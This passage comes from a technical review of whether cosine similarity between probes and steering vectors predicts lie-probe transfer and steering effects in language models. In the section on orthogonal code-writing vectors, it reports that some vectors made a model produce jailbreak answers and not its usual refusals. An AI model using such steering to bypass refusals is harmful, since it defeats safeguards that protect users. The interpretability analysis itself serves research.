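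Ying and colleagues attribute this to their activations having fewer than 200 effective dimensions despite having 8,192 coordinates, which lets a probe put a lot of weight on directions in which activations barely vary. Suppose 90% of each probe's squared length lies in such directions, where the two probes are orthogonal, and the other 10% points the same way in both. The ordinary cosine is then 0.1, although the two probes give nearly the same scores.

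The ordinary cosine is also the same in both directions of transfer, so it can't explain why truth probes do slightly better than chance on the expectation-inverted lies while the probe for those lies does much worse than chance on truth. The weighted cosine can differ between the two directions of transfer because Σ comes from the test domain.

Other evidence for the ordinary cosine is similarly modest. Ying and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Azizian and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.59 (R² = 0.35) between the cosine and transfer across tasks.

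### How much of the 0.98 follows from the definition

The weighted cosine uses the test domain twice. Σ comes from its texts, and one of the two probes learned from its labels. Call this probe $B$ and the probe from the other domain $A$. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the test domain's class means, with both classes equally common. If $B$ is the best linear probe for its domain, $w_B$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, so $\Sigma w_B$ is proportional to $\Delta$. The numerator of the weighted cosine is then proportional to $w_A\cdot\Delta$, the gap between the average scores that $A$ gives to the two classes. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of $A$'s scores gives the correlation between those scores and the labels, up to a constant. The result is

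$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{r_A}{r_B},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the correlations of each probe's scores with the test labels. The weighted cosine is thus $A$'s performance on the test domain as a fraction of the best possible linear performance.

The straight line follows almost directly. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, the AUROC of $A$ is $\Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,r_A/\sqrt{1-r_A^2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the result for $r_B = 0.9$.

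| Weighted cosine | AUROC of probe A on the test domain |
|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The AUROC is close to one half plus half the cosine throughout this range, and a straight line through these values has an R² of 0.998. Domains with a different $r_B$ would give slightly different curves. An AUROC above 0.95 implies that $r_B$ is above about 0.76, and for $r_B$ between 0.76 and 0.98, a cosine of 0.5 gives an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.79. So one should expect an R² a little below 1.

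Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical account of the linear relationship to future work, and this calculation supplies most of one. In their simulations, they generated labelled data from five distributions in 500 to 1,000 dimensions. For each distribution, they trained a reference probe with linear discriminant analysis, built other probes at varying angles to it and tested them all on the same data. The weighted cosine had an R² of 0.957 to 0.999, and the ordinary cosine had an R² of 0.012 to 0.553. The high values mainly confirm the algebra, because linear discriminant analysis gives exactly the probe that the derivation assumes. The low values show that the ordinary cosine can fail completely when most dimensions have little variance. However, they depend on how the researchers chose the simulated probes, so the 0.56 from Llama is a better guide to real probes.

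The real experiment shows that trained probes come close enough to the best linear probe for the identity to hold approximately, even with far fewer texts than coordinates. It doesn't show that a weighted cosine can predict transfer to an unlabelled domain, because training probe $B$ requires labels from that domain, and anyone who has them can measure the AUROC directly. The weighted cosine is more useful when someone has published a probe for the new domain but not its labelled texts, since estimating Σ requires only unlabelled texts.

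### Low similarity between probes with a shared direction available

Two probes can transfer poorly even when the model has a direction that works for both domains. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all domains together, it performed about as well on each as the best single-domain probe, including on the two kinds of lie. Training a probe on one domain does not favor the direction that also works in others.

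They also extracted several general truth directions in sequence, each time removing the direction they had found and training again on what remained. The first five were perpendicular to one another, so their ordinary cosines were exactly 0, yet all five classified well across the domains. The accuracy of the first ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on an insider-trading benchmark. If two probes' scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with the labels and are otherwise unrelated, their weighted cosine, which is the correlation between the scores, is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, however small their ordinary cosine is.

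Good transfer did not imply good steering. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues added truth directions at layer 15 and measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type on about 1,000 factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small. They suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which doesn't help on factual questions.

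The way probes are fitted can determine whether they are less similar in a chat model than in its base model. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethical truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version. The similarity between the probes also fell. In two Qwen models, the similarity fell only when the researchers fitted the probes with a penalty 10,000 times stronger.

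### Agreement within one concept's data

The cosine that best predicts steering so far is between the examples for a single concept. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) and Braun's later thesis study 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour, the researchers added the average activation difference at layer 13 while the model answered 500 held-out multiple-choice questions. They measured the effect on each question as the change in the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer.

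Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions overall, and on 3% to 50% of them for individual behaviours. For the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, it raised the log-odds of the target answer by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, depending on how the researchers wrote the training prompts. Shifts of that size multiply the odds by about 8 to 23. Steering still moved the model the wrong way on 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions for these behaviours. For the six hardest, the average effect was negative with some prompts, and steering moved the model the wrong way on about half of the questions.

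The average cosine between the individual differences and their mean had a significant rank correlation, across the 36 behaviours, with both the size of the effect and the share of questions that moved the wrong way. The thesis also gives the typical length of a difference divided by the length of the steering vector, which was near 2 for the easiest behaviours and above 4 for the hardest. These ratios translate into cosines. Let $d_i$ be the differences and $s$ their average, and suppose that all the differences have about the same length $L$. Then

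$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos(d_i, s) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{d_i\cdot s}{L\,\|s\|} = \frac{\|s\|}{L},$$

so the average cosines were about 0.5 and below 0.25. The average cosine between pairs of differences is roughly the square of this, about 0.25 for the easiest behaviours and below 0.06 for the hardest. A threshold for one of these measures is therefore no use for the other.

Some of the relationship with effect size comes from the length of the vector. The differences have similar lengths across behaviours, so their average is longer when they point in more similar directions. Braun and colleagues added each vector without rescaling it, so behaviours with a cosine of 0.5 were steered with vectors at least twice as long as those for behaviours below 0.25. If the effect were proportional to length, the cosine would predict effect size even if a unit step worked equally well for every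 behaviour. The share of questions that moved the wrong way is better evidence, because it depends on the sign of the effect and much less on its size.

The cosine also depends on how researchers pair the examples. Pairing each positive example with a negative one from a different question doesn't change the average difference, and so doesn't change the steering vector. But each $d_i$ then also includes differences between the two questions, which lowers the cosine. A low cosine from unmatched data is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour will be hard to steer.

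A comparison in the thesis suggests that raising this cosine doesn't improve steering. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some of which began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. The instructions made the activation differences agree much more. With some of these prompts, vectors from only ten pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most behaviours. Yet no kind of prompt consistently gave better steering than the others. This is probably because every positive prompt for a behaviour contains the same instruction, which changes the activations in the same way in every pair, even if that change has little to do with the behaviour. The cosine predicts which behaviours are easier to steer when the prompt format is fixed, but a higher cosine from a different format doesn't mean a better vector.

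Separation between the classes was a similar predictor, with behaviours easier to steer when positive and negative activations overlapped less along the steering direction. Probes separated the two classes even for the behaviours that were hardest to steer, but this is weak evidence because Braun fitted and evaluated them on the same 1,000 activations, far fewer than the model's 4,096 dimensions.

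All of these results come from one model and from questions with two possible answers. A high cosine among the examples for one behaviour does not show whether its direction is similar to another behaviour's.

### Text and image vectors for the same concept

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the cosine between their text and image directions for a concept predicts steering. They computed each direction from 100 pairs of sentences or edited images, then steered text with the image vectors and images with the text vectors in all three of their models. Another language model judged whether each output had moved towards the intended end of the concept, such as happy rather than sad. Their main measure, recovery, compares success over a range of steering strengths. It is the success of the vector from the other medium divided by the success of the vector from the same medium, so a value of 1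 means both worked equally well.

Across 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery was 0.38. The Pearson correlation was 0.22, so a straight line accounts for about 5% of the variation in recovery. The results differ widely between models. The table gives the rank correlations of the cosine with recovery and with the success of the transferred vector alone.

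| Model | Transfer | With recovery | With transferred vector's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | Text to image | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| UniAR | Image to text | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Emu3.5 | Text to image | −0.27 | 0.42 |
| Emu3.5 | Image to text | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Liquid | Text to image | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| Liquid | Image to text | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Zeng and colleagues point out that the correlation with recovery is strongest where the vector from the same medium steers best, and the denominator of the ratio is therefore reliable. In the last column, however, the cosine for Emu3.5 is unrelated to how well image vectors steer text, which suggests that its correlation with recovery comes from the denominator, the success of the text vectors on text. Only the text-to-image result in UniAR is strong on both measures. Each correlation also uses 21 points from seven concepts at three depths, so the effective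 sample is smaller than 21.

Even in UniAR, the cosine separates good transfer from slightly worse transfer. At the middle layers, object size had a cosine of −0.02, and its text vector recovered 73% of the image vector's effect on images. Colour had a cosine of 0.60 and a recovery of 100%. Age had the highest recovery, 129%, with a cosine of only 0.31.

In Emu3.5, text vectors steered images well although most cosines were near zero. At the middle layers, colour had the highest cosine, 0.19, and the lowest recovery, 0.87, while age had a cosine of 0.07 and a recovery of 1.64. Recoveries this far above 1 are partly due to weak image vectors, which had an average success score of 0.44 when steering images in Emu3.5, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Sampling noise explains only some of the low cosines, because split-half agreement was at least 0.91 for every vector except the image vectors for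 emotion and left-right position in Emu3.5 and Liquid.

### Audio and text vectors for the same label

The cosine did much worse in a comparison of sound and text. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied three models that accept recordings and text. For each label, such as "angry" or "dog", they averaged the activations of the feed-forward neurons in all layers, once over recordings and once over short descriptions like "The speaker feels angry". They then computed the cosine between each label's audio average and every label's text average.

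If the cosine reflected the labels, pairs with matching labels would have higher cosines than pairs with different labels. For emotion, speaker gender and spoken language, whether the labels matched explained less than 2% of the variation in the cosines in every model. For animal sounds, it explained at most 9.7%. Between 88% and 100% of the variation came from some labels having high or low cosines with every label in the other medium.

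These vectors are average activations, so the comparison doesn't show how difference directions would behave. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part of length 10 that all labels share and a perpendicular part of length 1 that is specific to its label. Even if the specific parts for "angry" in audio and text were identical, they would add only $1/101$, or about 0.01, to the cosine. Subtracting the average over the other labels would remove most of the shared part.

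Lin and colleagues subtract this average before they look for neurons that respond to one label in both audio and text. Whether the labels matched explained 9% to 92% of the variation in neuron overlap, which was more than it explained for the cosine in every model and task. But their method both replaces whole vectors with selected neurons and removes the average. Cosines between the subtracted vectors would show how much of the improvement comes from the subtraction alone.

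The models connect text with recordings. Lin and colleagues shifted the shared neurons along a direction computed only from text. In 42 of 72 combinations of model and label, this made the model give the target label for recordings of something else more often than the same shift in random neurons did. In one model, the intervention could produce the answer "happy" for every silent recording.

However, neither cosine similarity nor neuron overlap predicts where this steering works. Across the twelve combinations of model and task, the share of labels that Lin and colleagues could steer has a rank correlation of about zero with the share of variation in either measure that matching labels explain. For neuron overlap, that share is highest for gender in DeSTA2.5-Audio, at 92%, but steering worked for neither of the two gender labels. Twelve combinations with two to nine labels each are too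 few to rule out a moderate relationship.

### Which cosines predict which outcomes

| Cosine | Outcome | Values in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance-weighted, between two probes | Transfer of a probe | About −0.4 to 1, judging by the AUROCs | Nearly exact, mostly by definition |
| Ordinary, between two probes | Transfer of a probe | Near 0 for most pairs | Ranks pairs fairly well, but the value itself is hard to interpret |
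| Between one concept's activation differences and their average | Strength and reliability of steering | Below 0.25 to about 0.5 | Ranks behaviours in one model, but not kinds of prompt |
| Ordinary, between text and image difference directions | Transfer of steering | About 0 to 0.60 | Strong in one of six settings |
| Ordinary, between average activations | Whether audio and text labels match | Not comparable across labels | Explains less than 10% of the variation |

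The highest cosine between a text and an image direction in the steering tests was 0.60, so the tests provide no evidence about how steering would transfer at 0.8. Steering could succeed even when the cosine was near zero, so a cosine near zero is not a reliable sign that two vectors will have different effects.

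## Interventions with nearly orthogonal vectors

In the transfer tests, low cosines were a by-product of how researchers built their vectors. Other researchers have made vectors orthogonal on purpose, then compared the vectors' effects on a model's output.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors for writing code

In 2024, two researchers reported on an online forum that they had found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that make Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, write code. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) cites the result as complicating the idea that each concept has one direction.

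The two researchers started from a method that needs no labelled examples. It searches for a vector of fixed length that, when added to the activations at layer 8, changes the activations at layer 16 as much as possible. One such vector, of length 7, made the model answer in Python. When asked how to build a bomb, the steered model defined a Python class called "Bomb".

They then trained new vectors to imitate this one. Let $\theta_0$ be the original vector and $A(\theta)$ the layer-16 activation, averaged over the prompt's tokens, when the model runs with $\theta$ added at layer 8. Gradient descent looked for

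$$\min_\theta\ \|A(\theta) - A(\theta_0)\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\cdot\theta_j = 0 \ \text{ for every earlier vector } \theta_j .$$

After each step, the procedure removed any component of $\theta$ along the earlier vectors, so the cosine between $\theta$ and each of them was zero up to rounding error. The procedure did not limit the new vectors' lengths, which rose to about 20.

The model's activations have 2,048 coordinates, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually orthogonal. The search produced 1,558 before further vectors shrank towards zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python but sometimes in another language such as JavaScript. Most vectors from about the 1,032nd onward instead produced refusals or jailbreaks (answers the model would normally refuse to give). For around the first 700 vectors, the output probabilities after the bomb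 question stayed very close to those under the original vector.

The researchers suggested that a common feature such as code might have many redundant directions. They repeated the search starting from vectors that made the model speak as an alien species or pose a science problem. Judging by the output probabilities, these rarer behaviours at first seemed to have fewer orthogonal copies. But after reading more of the outputs, the researchers found about 800 for each, which counts against the redundancy explanation. The evidence comes from one small model, and most of the published outputs are single answers to one question.

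### Whether the vectors share one effective direction

Perhaps only one direction $d$ matters for writing code, and every successful vector has a small component along it. Orthogonality limits how large these components can be. For $N$ mutually orthogonal vectors,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos^2(\theta_i, d) \le 1 ,$$

because the squared cosines are the shares of $d$'s squared length along $N$ perpendicular axes. At most 11 orthogonal vectors can have a cosine of 0.3 with $d$, a value that one commenter on the post first proposed. If 800 vectors have equal cosines with $d$, each is at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or 0.035.

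Length can make up for a small cosine. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 moves the activation 0.7 units along $d$, as much as a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.10. This fits the finding that some of the new vectors stopped producing code when the researchers shortened them to length 7. Limiting length should also reduce the number of orthogonal vectors that produce code, because at length 7 only about 98 of them could move the activation 0.7 units along $d$.

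Random vectors give a reason to doubt this explanation. In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of 0.022 with $d$, not far below 0.035. If only movement along $d$ mattered, at least one in 18 random vectors of length 20 would also make the model write code, which would be easy to test.

Averages of the vectors are a bigger problem for this explanation. If each of 20 vectors moves the activation far enough along $d$, their average does too. But the average of the first 20 code vectors produced an ordinary refusal, the average of three produced a jailbreak, and the average of two produced a mixture of refusals and code. When the researchers scaled the averages back up to the length of a single vector, the model wrote code again. The effect therefore depends on more than movement along one direction.

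### Whether later layers make the effects converge

Another commenter argued that the layers between 8 and 16 map orthogonal inputs to similar outputs. The commenter steered the model with each of the 1,558 vectors on a question about feeding a cat and compared the resulting layer-16 activations with those from the first vector. The cosine similarity was high for most vectors, lower for the last ones, which often fail to produce code, and low for random vectors.

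The search trained the vectors to match at layer 16, so some agreement there is expected, but the comparison shows that the match extends to an unrelated question. Comparing the changes from the unsteered activation would be more informative, because whole activations share a large common part.

The commenter attributed the convergence to the layers' nonlinearity. A linear map can also send orthogonal vectors to the same output, as $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ does with (1, 0) and (0, 1). But these two vectors share a component along (1, 1), so the linear version of this explanation reduces to the shared-direction explanation. The linear version also predicts that averages work, because a linear map sends the average of several inputs to the average of their outputs.

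An effect that grows with the square of a vector's length would fit the averages better. Suppose each vector at full length has effect 1 and the effects of different vectors add without interacting. In an average of $n$ vectors, each has $1/n$ of its length and contributes $1/n^2$, for a total of $1/n$. Scaling the average up by $\sqrt{n}$ restores the total to 1. Shortening a single vector from length 20 to 7 would leave 12% of its effect. A quadratic effect is plausible because the feed-forward layers of Qwen models multiply two functions of the same activation, but nobody has tested it here. A purely quadratic effect would be the same for a vector and its negative, so steering with the negatives would test this quickly.

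The vectors may also work through activations that the model never produces by itself, as their length suggests. But they work on many prompts, which is less typical of an adversarial trick. The researchers suggested checking whether the vectors are present in the activations when the model writes code unprompted, which would help show whether the model uses any of these directions.

### A theorem about vectors with identical effects

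Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that such duplicates are unavoidable. They approximate the model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, as a linear function of a small steering vector:

$$o(x, v, \alpha) \approx o(x, 0, 0) + \alpha J(x)\,v .$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, α is the steering strength and $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each logit per unit change in each activation coordinate. If $J(x) v_0 = 0$, adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as $v$.

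The vectors $v_0$ with this property form the null space of $J$. Adding different null-space components to $v$ can give two vectors that have identical effects but a cosine similarity of zero or less.

Venkatesh and Kurapath list three assumptions. The model must be differentiable almost everywhere, the prompts must be varied enough to show the trait at different levels, and $J$ must have rank at least 1, so that steering can have an effect. None of these implies that a nonzero $v_0$ exists, which requires the rank of $J$ to be lower than the number of coordinates, $d$. The rank can equal $d$ because the vocabulary is much larger than $d$. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the effective rank is usually much lower, but this would only show that some directions have a small effect on the logits, not that any have no effect.

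The proof also treats $J$ as the same for every prompt. The definition of equivalence requires identical outputs on all prompts, so $v_0$ would have to lie in the null space of every $J(x)$. But the null spaces for two prompts could both be large and still share no direction. The argument is sound for one prompt with an exact null space, but is approximate at best in other cases.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space by counting the principal axes along which activations vary noticeably over 200 prompts. They counted 57 to 63 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But 200 prompts can show variation along at most 199 axes, so at least 90% of the directions in either model would appear to be in the null space regardless of how the model used them. The count also measures the directions in which activations vary, which may differ from those to which the output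 is sensitive. They acknowledge that they did not verify the connection between the two.

### How much the orthogonal additions changed

Their experiments cover five traits in Llama and Qwen: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference direction $v$ from 50 prompt pairs at a middle layer. They then steered with $v$ and with $v + v_\perp$, where $v_\perp$ is a random vector orthogonal to $v$, and used classifiers to score the outputs on 100 test prompts. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, and called the vectors equivalent if $d$ was below 0.2. Over ten random vectors per trait, $d$ averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

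These vectors were probably far from orthogonal to each other, because the random vector had length 1 while $v$ was a raw difference of means. If $v$ has length 3, for example, its cosine with $v + v_\perp$ is $3/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.95. The result shows that a small random addition to a steering vector makes little difference to the scores, which is unsurprising. With 100 outputs per condition, sampling noise alone gives a typical Cohen's $d$ of about 0.11, so the measured values are about what two identical vectors would produce.

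Some of their other results exceed the limit they set. With 50 random vectors per trait, the average Cohen's $d$ was 0.24 for politeness and 0.27 for sentiment in Llama, and 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen. For truthfulness and agreeableness, it reached about 0.7 on prompts like those that produced $v$. They attribute the 0.7 to noisy classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation of the scores, which makes Cohen's $d$ smaller for the same difference in means.

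The comparison between extraction methods comes closer to testing low cosines. It used two steering vectors for each trait, the mean difference and the first principal component of the activations. The table gives the cosine between the two vectors and Cohen's $d$ between their effects. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which $v_\perp$ had the same length as $v$. They show how far the logits moved when the model was steered with $v$, and how much further they moved when $v_\perp$ was added.

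| Trait | Model | Cosine | Cohen's d | Logit change from v | Further change from v⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Llama | −0.33 | −0.07 | 120 | 85 |
| Agreeableness | Qwen | 0.24 | −0.02 | 76 | 65 |
| Formality | Llama | 0.20 | 0.23 | 119 | 64 |
| Formality | Qwen | 0.14 | 0.14 | 44 | 41 |
| Politeness | Llama | 0.32 | 0.09 | 117 | 99 |
| Politeness | Qwen | 0.27 | 0.25 | 53 | 53 |
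| Sentiment | Llama | −0.54 | 0.19 | 88 | 62 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.21 | 0.01 | 68 | 63 |
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.08 | −0.11 | 206 | 121 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | −0.32 | −0.10 | 113 | 118 |

Venkatesh and Kurapath highlight sentiment in Llama, where a principal component and a mean difference vector had nearly the same effect despite a cosine of −0.54. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the negative cosine may only mean that the component points in the opposite direction along the sentiment axis. If so, it should have lowered sentiment where the mean difference raised it. The easiest explanation for their similar effects is that neither vector changed the sentiment scores much.

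Similar effects are only informative if both vectors have a clear effect compared with no steering. A vector that raised a trait by 0.15 standard deviations would count as equivalent to one that did nothing. None of their tables compares steering with no steering in these units. Steering does change the logits, but a distance of 88 across Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is a typical change of 0.25 per token, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

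The last column is evidence against the null-space account. Adding $v_\perp$ moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering did, whereas it should have barely moved them if most directions were inert.

Venkatesh and Kurapath compare this movement with the change caused by replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. The ratio ranged from 0.47 to 0.73, and they take a ratio below 1 as a sign of equivalence. But the replacement both removes the effect of $v$ and adds a new one. If steering moves the logits by $b$ and an unrelated vector moves them by $r$, the replacement should move them by about $\sqrt{b^2 + r^2}$, which is always more than $r$. This formula matches the reported distance to within about 7% in nine of the ten cases. The ratio would therefore be below 1 even if $v_\perp$ were as disruptive as any other direction.

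The forum vectors are much better evidence that orthogonal vectors can have the same effect, since the model visibly wrote code. Nguyen and colleagues' optimised chain-of-thought vectors, which were almost orthogonal to the mean differences, are weaker evidence of this.

### Near-orthogonal directions with different effects

The forum researchers selected vectors that had the same effect, but nearly orthogonal directions derived from different kinds of data can have quite different effects. Kocielnik and colleagues studied whether steering a model towards risk changes its self-descriptions, its behavior, or both.

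The steering vectors came from four sources: instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular game, the model's own high-risk and low-risk choices in that game, descriptions of a risk-loving person, and broad personality profiles that never mention risk. The experiments used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The behavioural tests were games in which the model chose how many cards to turn over or how many times to pump a balloon, and lost its winnings if it went too far. The self-report tests were a general personality questionnaire and one about risky activities.

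To make vectors comparable, they scaled each one by how much activations normally vary along it. They steered in both directions and divided the difference between the two results by the standard deviation that random vectors produced. They counted an effect if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations in the intended direction.

| Source of the vector | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
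|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The average absolute cosine was 0.41 higher between directions that move the same kind of output than between directions that move different kinds. Kocielnik and colleagues describe directions that move different kinds of output as nearly orthogonal.

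Even when the cosine is low, the small overlap could carry the effect, as the shared-direction explanation proposes for the code vectors. The test was to delete from each vector its components along the directions that change the other kind of output. The task-instruction vectors kept 97% of their effect on behaviour and 102% of their effect on self-report, and the own-choice vectors kept 92% of their effect on behaviour, so the overlap contributes little.

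Combining a behaviour vector with a self-report vector moved both the model's behaviour and its self-description in the same direction in 91% of cases. Reversing the sign of the self-report vector made the model describe itself as cautious while taking more risk, or as risk-seeking while taking less, in 69% to 89% of cases depending on the model. The researchers had chosen vectors with a strong effect on one output and a limited effect on the other, so the results are better evidence that the two can be moved in opposite directions than that this is typical.

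In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, steering a speech model failed to produce anger or happiness, whose directions are nearly the same as the direction for surprise. It worked for sadness, whose cosine with the nearest other emotion was 0.58 below its cosine with itself.

### Where separate directions depend on the same computation

The risk-taking experiments also include separate directions with the same effect. The task-instruction and own-choice vectors both change the model's behaviour, and each kept about 92% of its effect after Kocielnik and colleagues removed its overlap with the other. When they then deleted those same directions from the model's activations at every layer and token as it ran, the task-instruction vectors kept 61% of their effect and the own-choice vectors 40%. Vectors that are separate where they enter the model therefore seem to rely partly on the same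 later activations, much as the commenter proposed for the code vectors. Deleting directions everywhere can also damage the model's ability to answer, so these losses may overstate how much the vectors share.

A vector's overlaps with separate directions can also add up. When Kocielnik and colleagues deleted the directions of one other self-report source, vectors from descriptions of a risk-taker kept 72% of their effect on self-report, on average. When they deleted the directions of all the other sources together, the vectors kept 7%. This can happen even when every cosine is small. For example, a vector with 100 equal coordinates has a cosine of only 0.1 with each coordinate axis, yet it lies entirely in the space that the axes span. A low cosine with each of several known directions is therefore weak evidence that a direction is new.

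### Claims that a near-zero cosine supports

When two concept vectors have a near-zero cosine at a layer, adding one to the activation at that layer hardly changes the activation's projection onto the other, and deleting one direction leaves the other nearly intact. The change in the projection equals the length of the added vector times the cosine, so a long vector can still have an effect. At a cosine of 0.035, a vector of length 20 shifts the projection by 0.7, which could matter if activations normally vary by much less along that direction.

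A near-zero cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't support the claim that they represent different concepts or will have different effects, since later layers can combine what is separate at the injection layer. Supporting that claim requires steering with both vectors at comparable strengths and measuring the same outputs for each, with random vectors as a control. Comparing the changes that each vector causes at a later layer takes less compute, and it can reveal convergence that the cosine at the injection layer doesn't reflect.

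A moderate cosine between two vectors doesn't show that either one steers the model. In Qwen-3.5 9B, Nguyen and colleagues computed contrastive vectors for the same hint from different datasets. The vectors had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with each other, but steering had no measurable effect on behaviour.

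## Comparing cosines across layers and models

Researchers usually compute a cosine between two vectors from the same layer of one model. Some also compare vectors from different layers, or compare cosines from different models. Comparing across layers is easier because all layers of a model share the same residual stream coordinates.

### Whether layers are comparable

Nguyen and colleagues treat vectors from different layers as comparable for this reason. They chose the steering layer separately for each hint, so their contrastive vectors for Gemma-3 12B come from layers 7 to 41. The vectors for the professor's opinion (layer 15), the metadata block (layer 12) and the insider tip (layer 41) had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. The highest cosine was between the vectors from layers 15 and 41. The vector for the grader hint, from layer 7, had cosines of −0.13 to −0.20 with the others.

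Kocielnik and colleagues found that most risk directions have little similarity to their own versions from distant layers. They extracted each direction separately at many layers and computed the absolute cosine between its versions. In all four models and for every kind of source, the cosine was about 0.5 for versions two layers apart and, with one exception, close to chance for versions eight layers apart. The exception was a direction computed from the model's own responses while it played a persona such as "risk-seeking and bold". Its versions still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 when they were 14 to 16 layers apart.

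The exception may explain why the two studies disagree. Kocielnik and colleagues took activations from the last token of the prompt for most of their directions, but averaged over the response for the persona direction. Nguyen and colleagues also averaged over the response. Averaging preserves features that are stable across tokens, such as topic or tone, and these may also change less across layers. Extracting a direction for the same concept both ways in one model would test this.

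Outlier dimensions are another possible explanation. Massive activations stay in the same coordinates through the middle layers, so one or two coordinates could largely determine the cosine between vectors from distant layers, with either sign. In Gemma-3 4B, the grader and insider-tip vectors come from layers 33 and 15 and have a cosine of −0.84, while the metadata and grader vectors come from adjacent layers, 32 and 33, and have a cosine of only 0.05.

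Nguyen and colleagues judge all of these values against the isotropic baseline. A better baseline uses the covariance matrices of both layers, $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$. For independent chance directions, the derivation for a single layer extends to

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_a\Sigma_b)}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_a\;\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_b} .$$

Suppose one axis holds half of the variance in each of two layers. If the layers share that axis, the typical chance cosine between them is about 0.34, the same as within one layer. If their axes are perpendicular, the typical chance cosine is about 0.01 in 4,096 dimensions.

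### What makes a direction change with depth

Since layers only add to the residual stream, the difference direction $k$ layers later is $v_{l+k} = v_l + u$, where $u$ is the difference in what the layers in between added. If $u$ is perpendicular to $v_l$, then

$$\cos(v_l, v_{l+k}) = \frac{\|v_l\|}{\|v_{l+k}\|} .$$

If every layer added a perpendicular update of the same length, the cosine between layers 12 and 20 would be $\sqrt{12/20}$, or 0.77. The measured decay is much faster. With perpendicular updates, a cosine of 0.5 after two layers means the direction doubled in length, so the same rate over eight layers would make it 16 times as long. A direction is unlikely to grow that quickly through the middle of a model, so later layers probably also cancel some of what earlier layers wrote. Measuring the direction's length at each layer would show how much of the decay comes from growth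 and how much from cancellation.

A vector can still have its usual effect when added at a different layer. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder latents that make a model follow a supplied document when it contradicts what the model learned in training. For one latent in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B, they found the most similar decoder vectors in other layers. The cosines were high in adjacent layers, and both the cosines and the vectors' steering effects declined with distance. Choosing the best match from about 131,000 latents in each layer doesn't by itself explain the high cosines, because the best match among that many random vectors would reach only about 0.08 in an isotropic space.

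Zhang and colleagues found that the layer-28 vector itself steered about as well when they added it to earlier layers. This is expected if the stream is additive, because the added vector carries through to layer 28. It does not show that earlier layers represent the concept with the same vector. A cross-layer cosine shows how much a vector added at one layer would project onto a direction at a later one if the layers in between did not change it. It is weak evidence about whether the two layers represent a concept in the same way.

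Depth also affects cosines between two directions from the same layer. Kocielnik and colleagues fitted a regression to 1,296 absolute cosines, from 36 pairs of extraction methods at several layers of four models. The types of source the two directions came from explained 60% of the variation, depth explained 4.5% and the model 0.6%. Depth affected almost only pairs from the same type of source. Self-report directions became more similar to one another between about a quarter and half of the way through the model and then stayed similar, while their cosines with the own-choice directions were near zero at every depth.

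A comparison between models should use relative depth, because the same layer number can fall at different depths. Layer 24, for example, is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B.

### Averaging before or after taking the cosine

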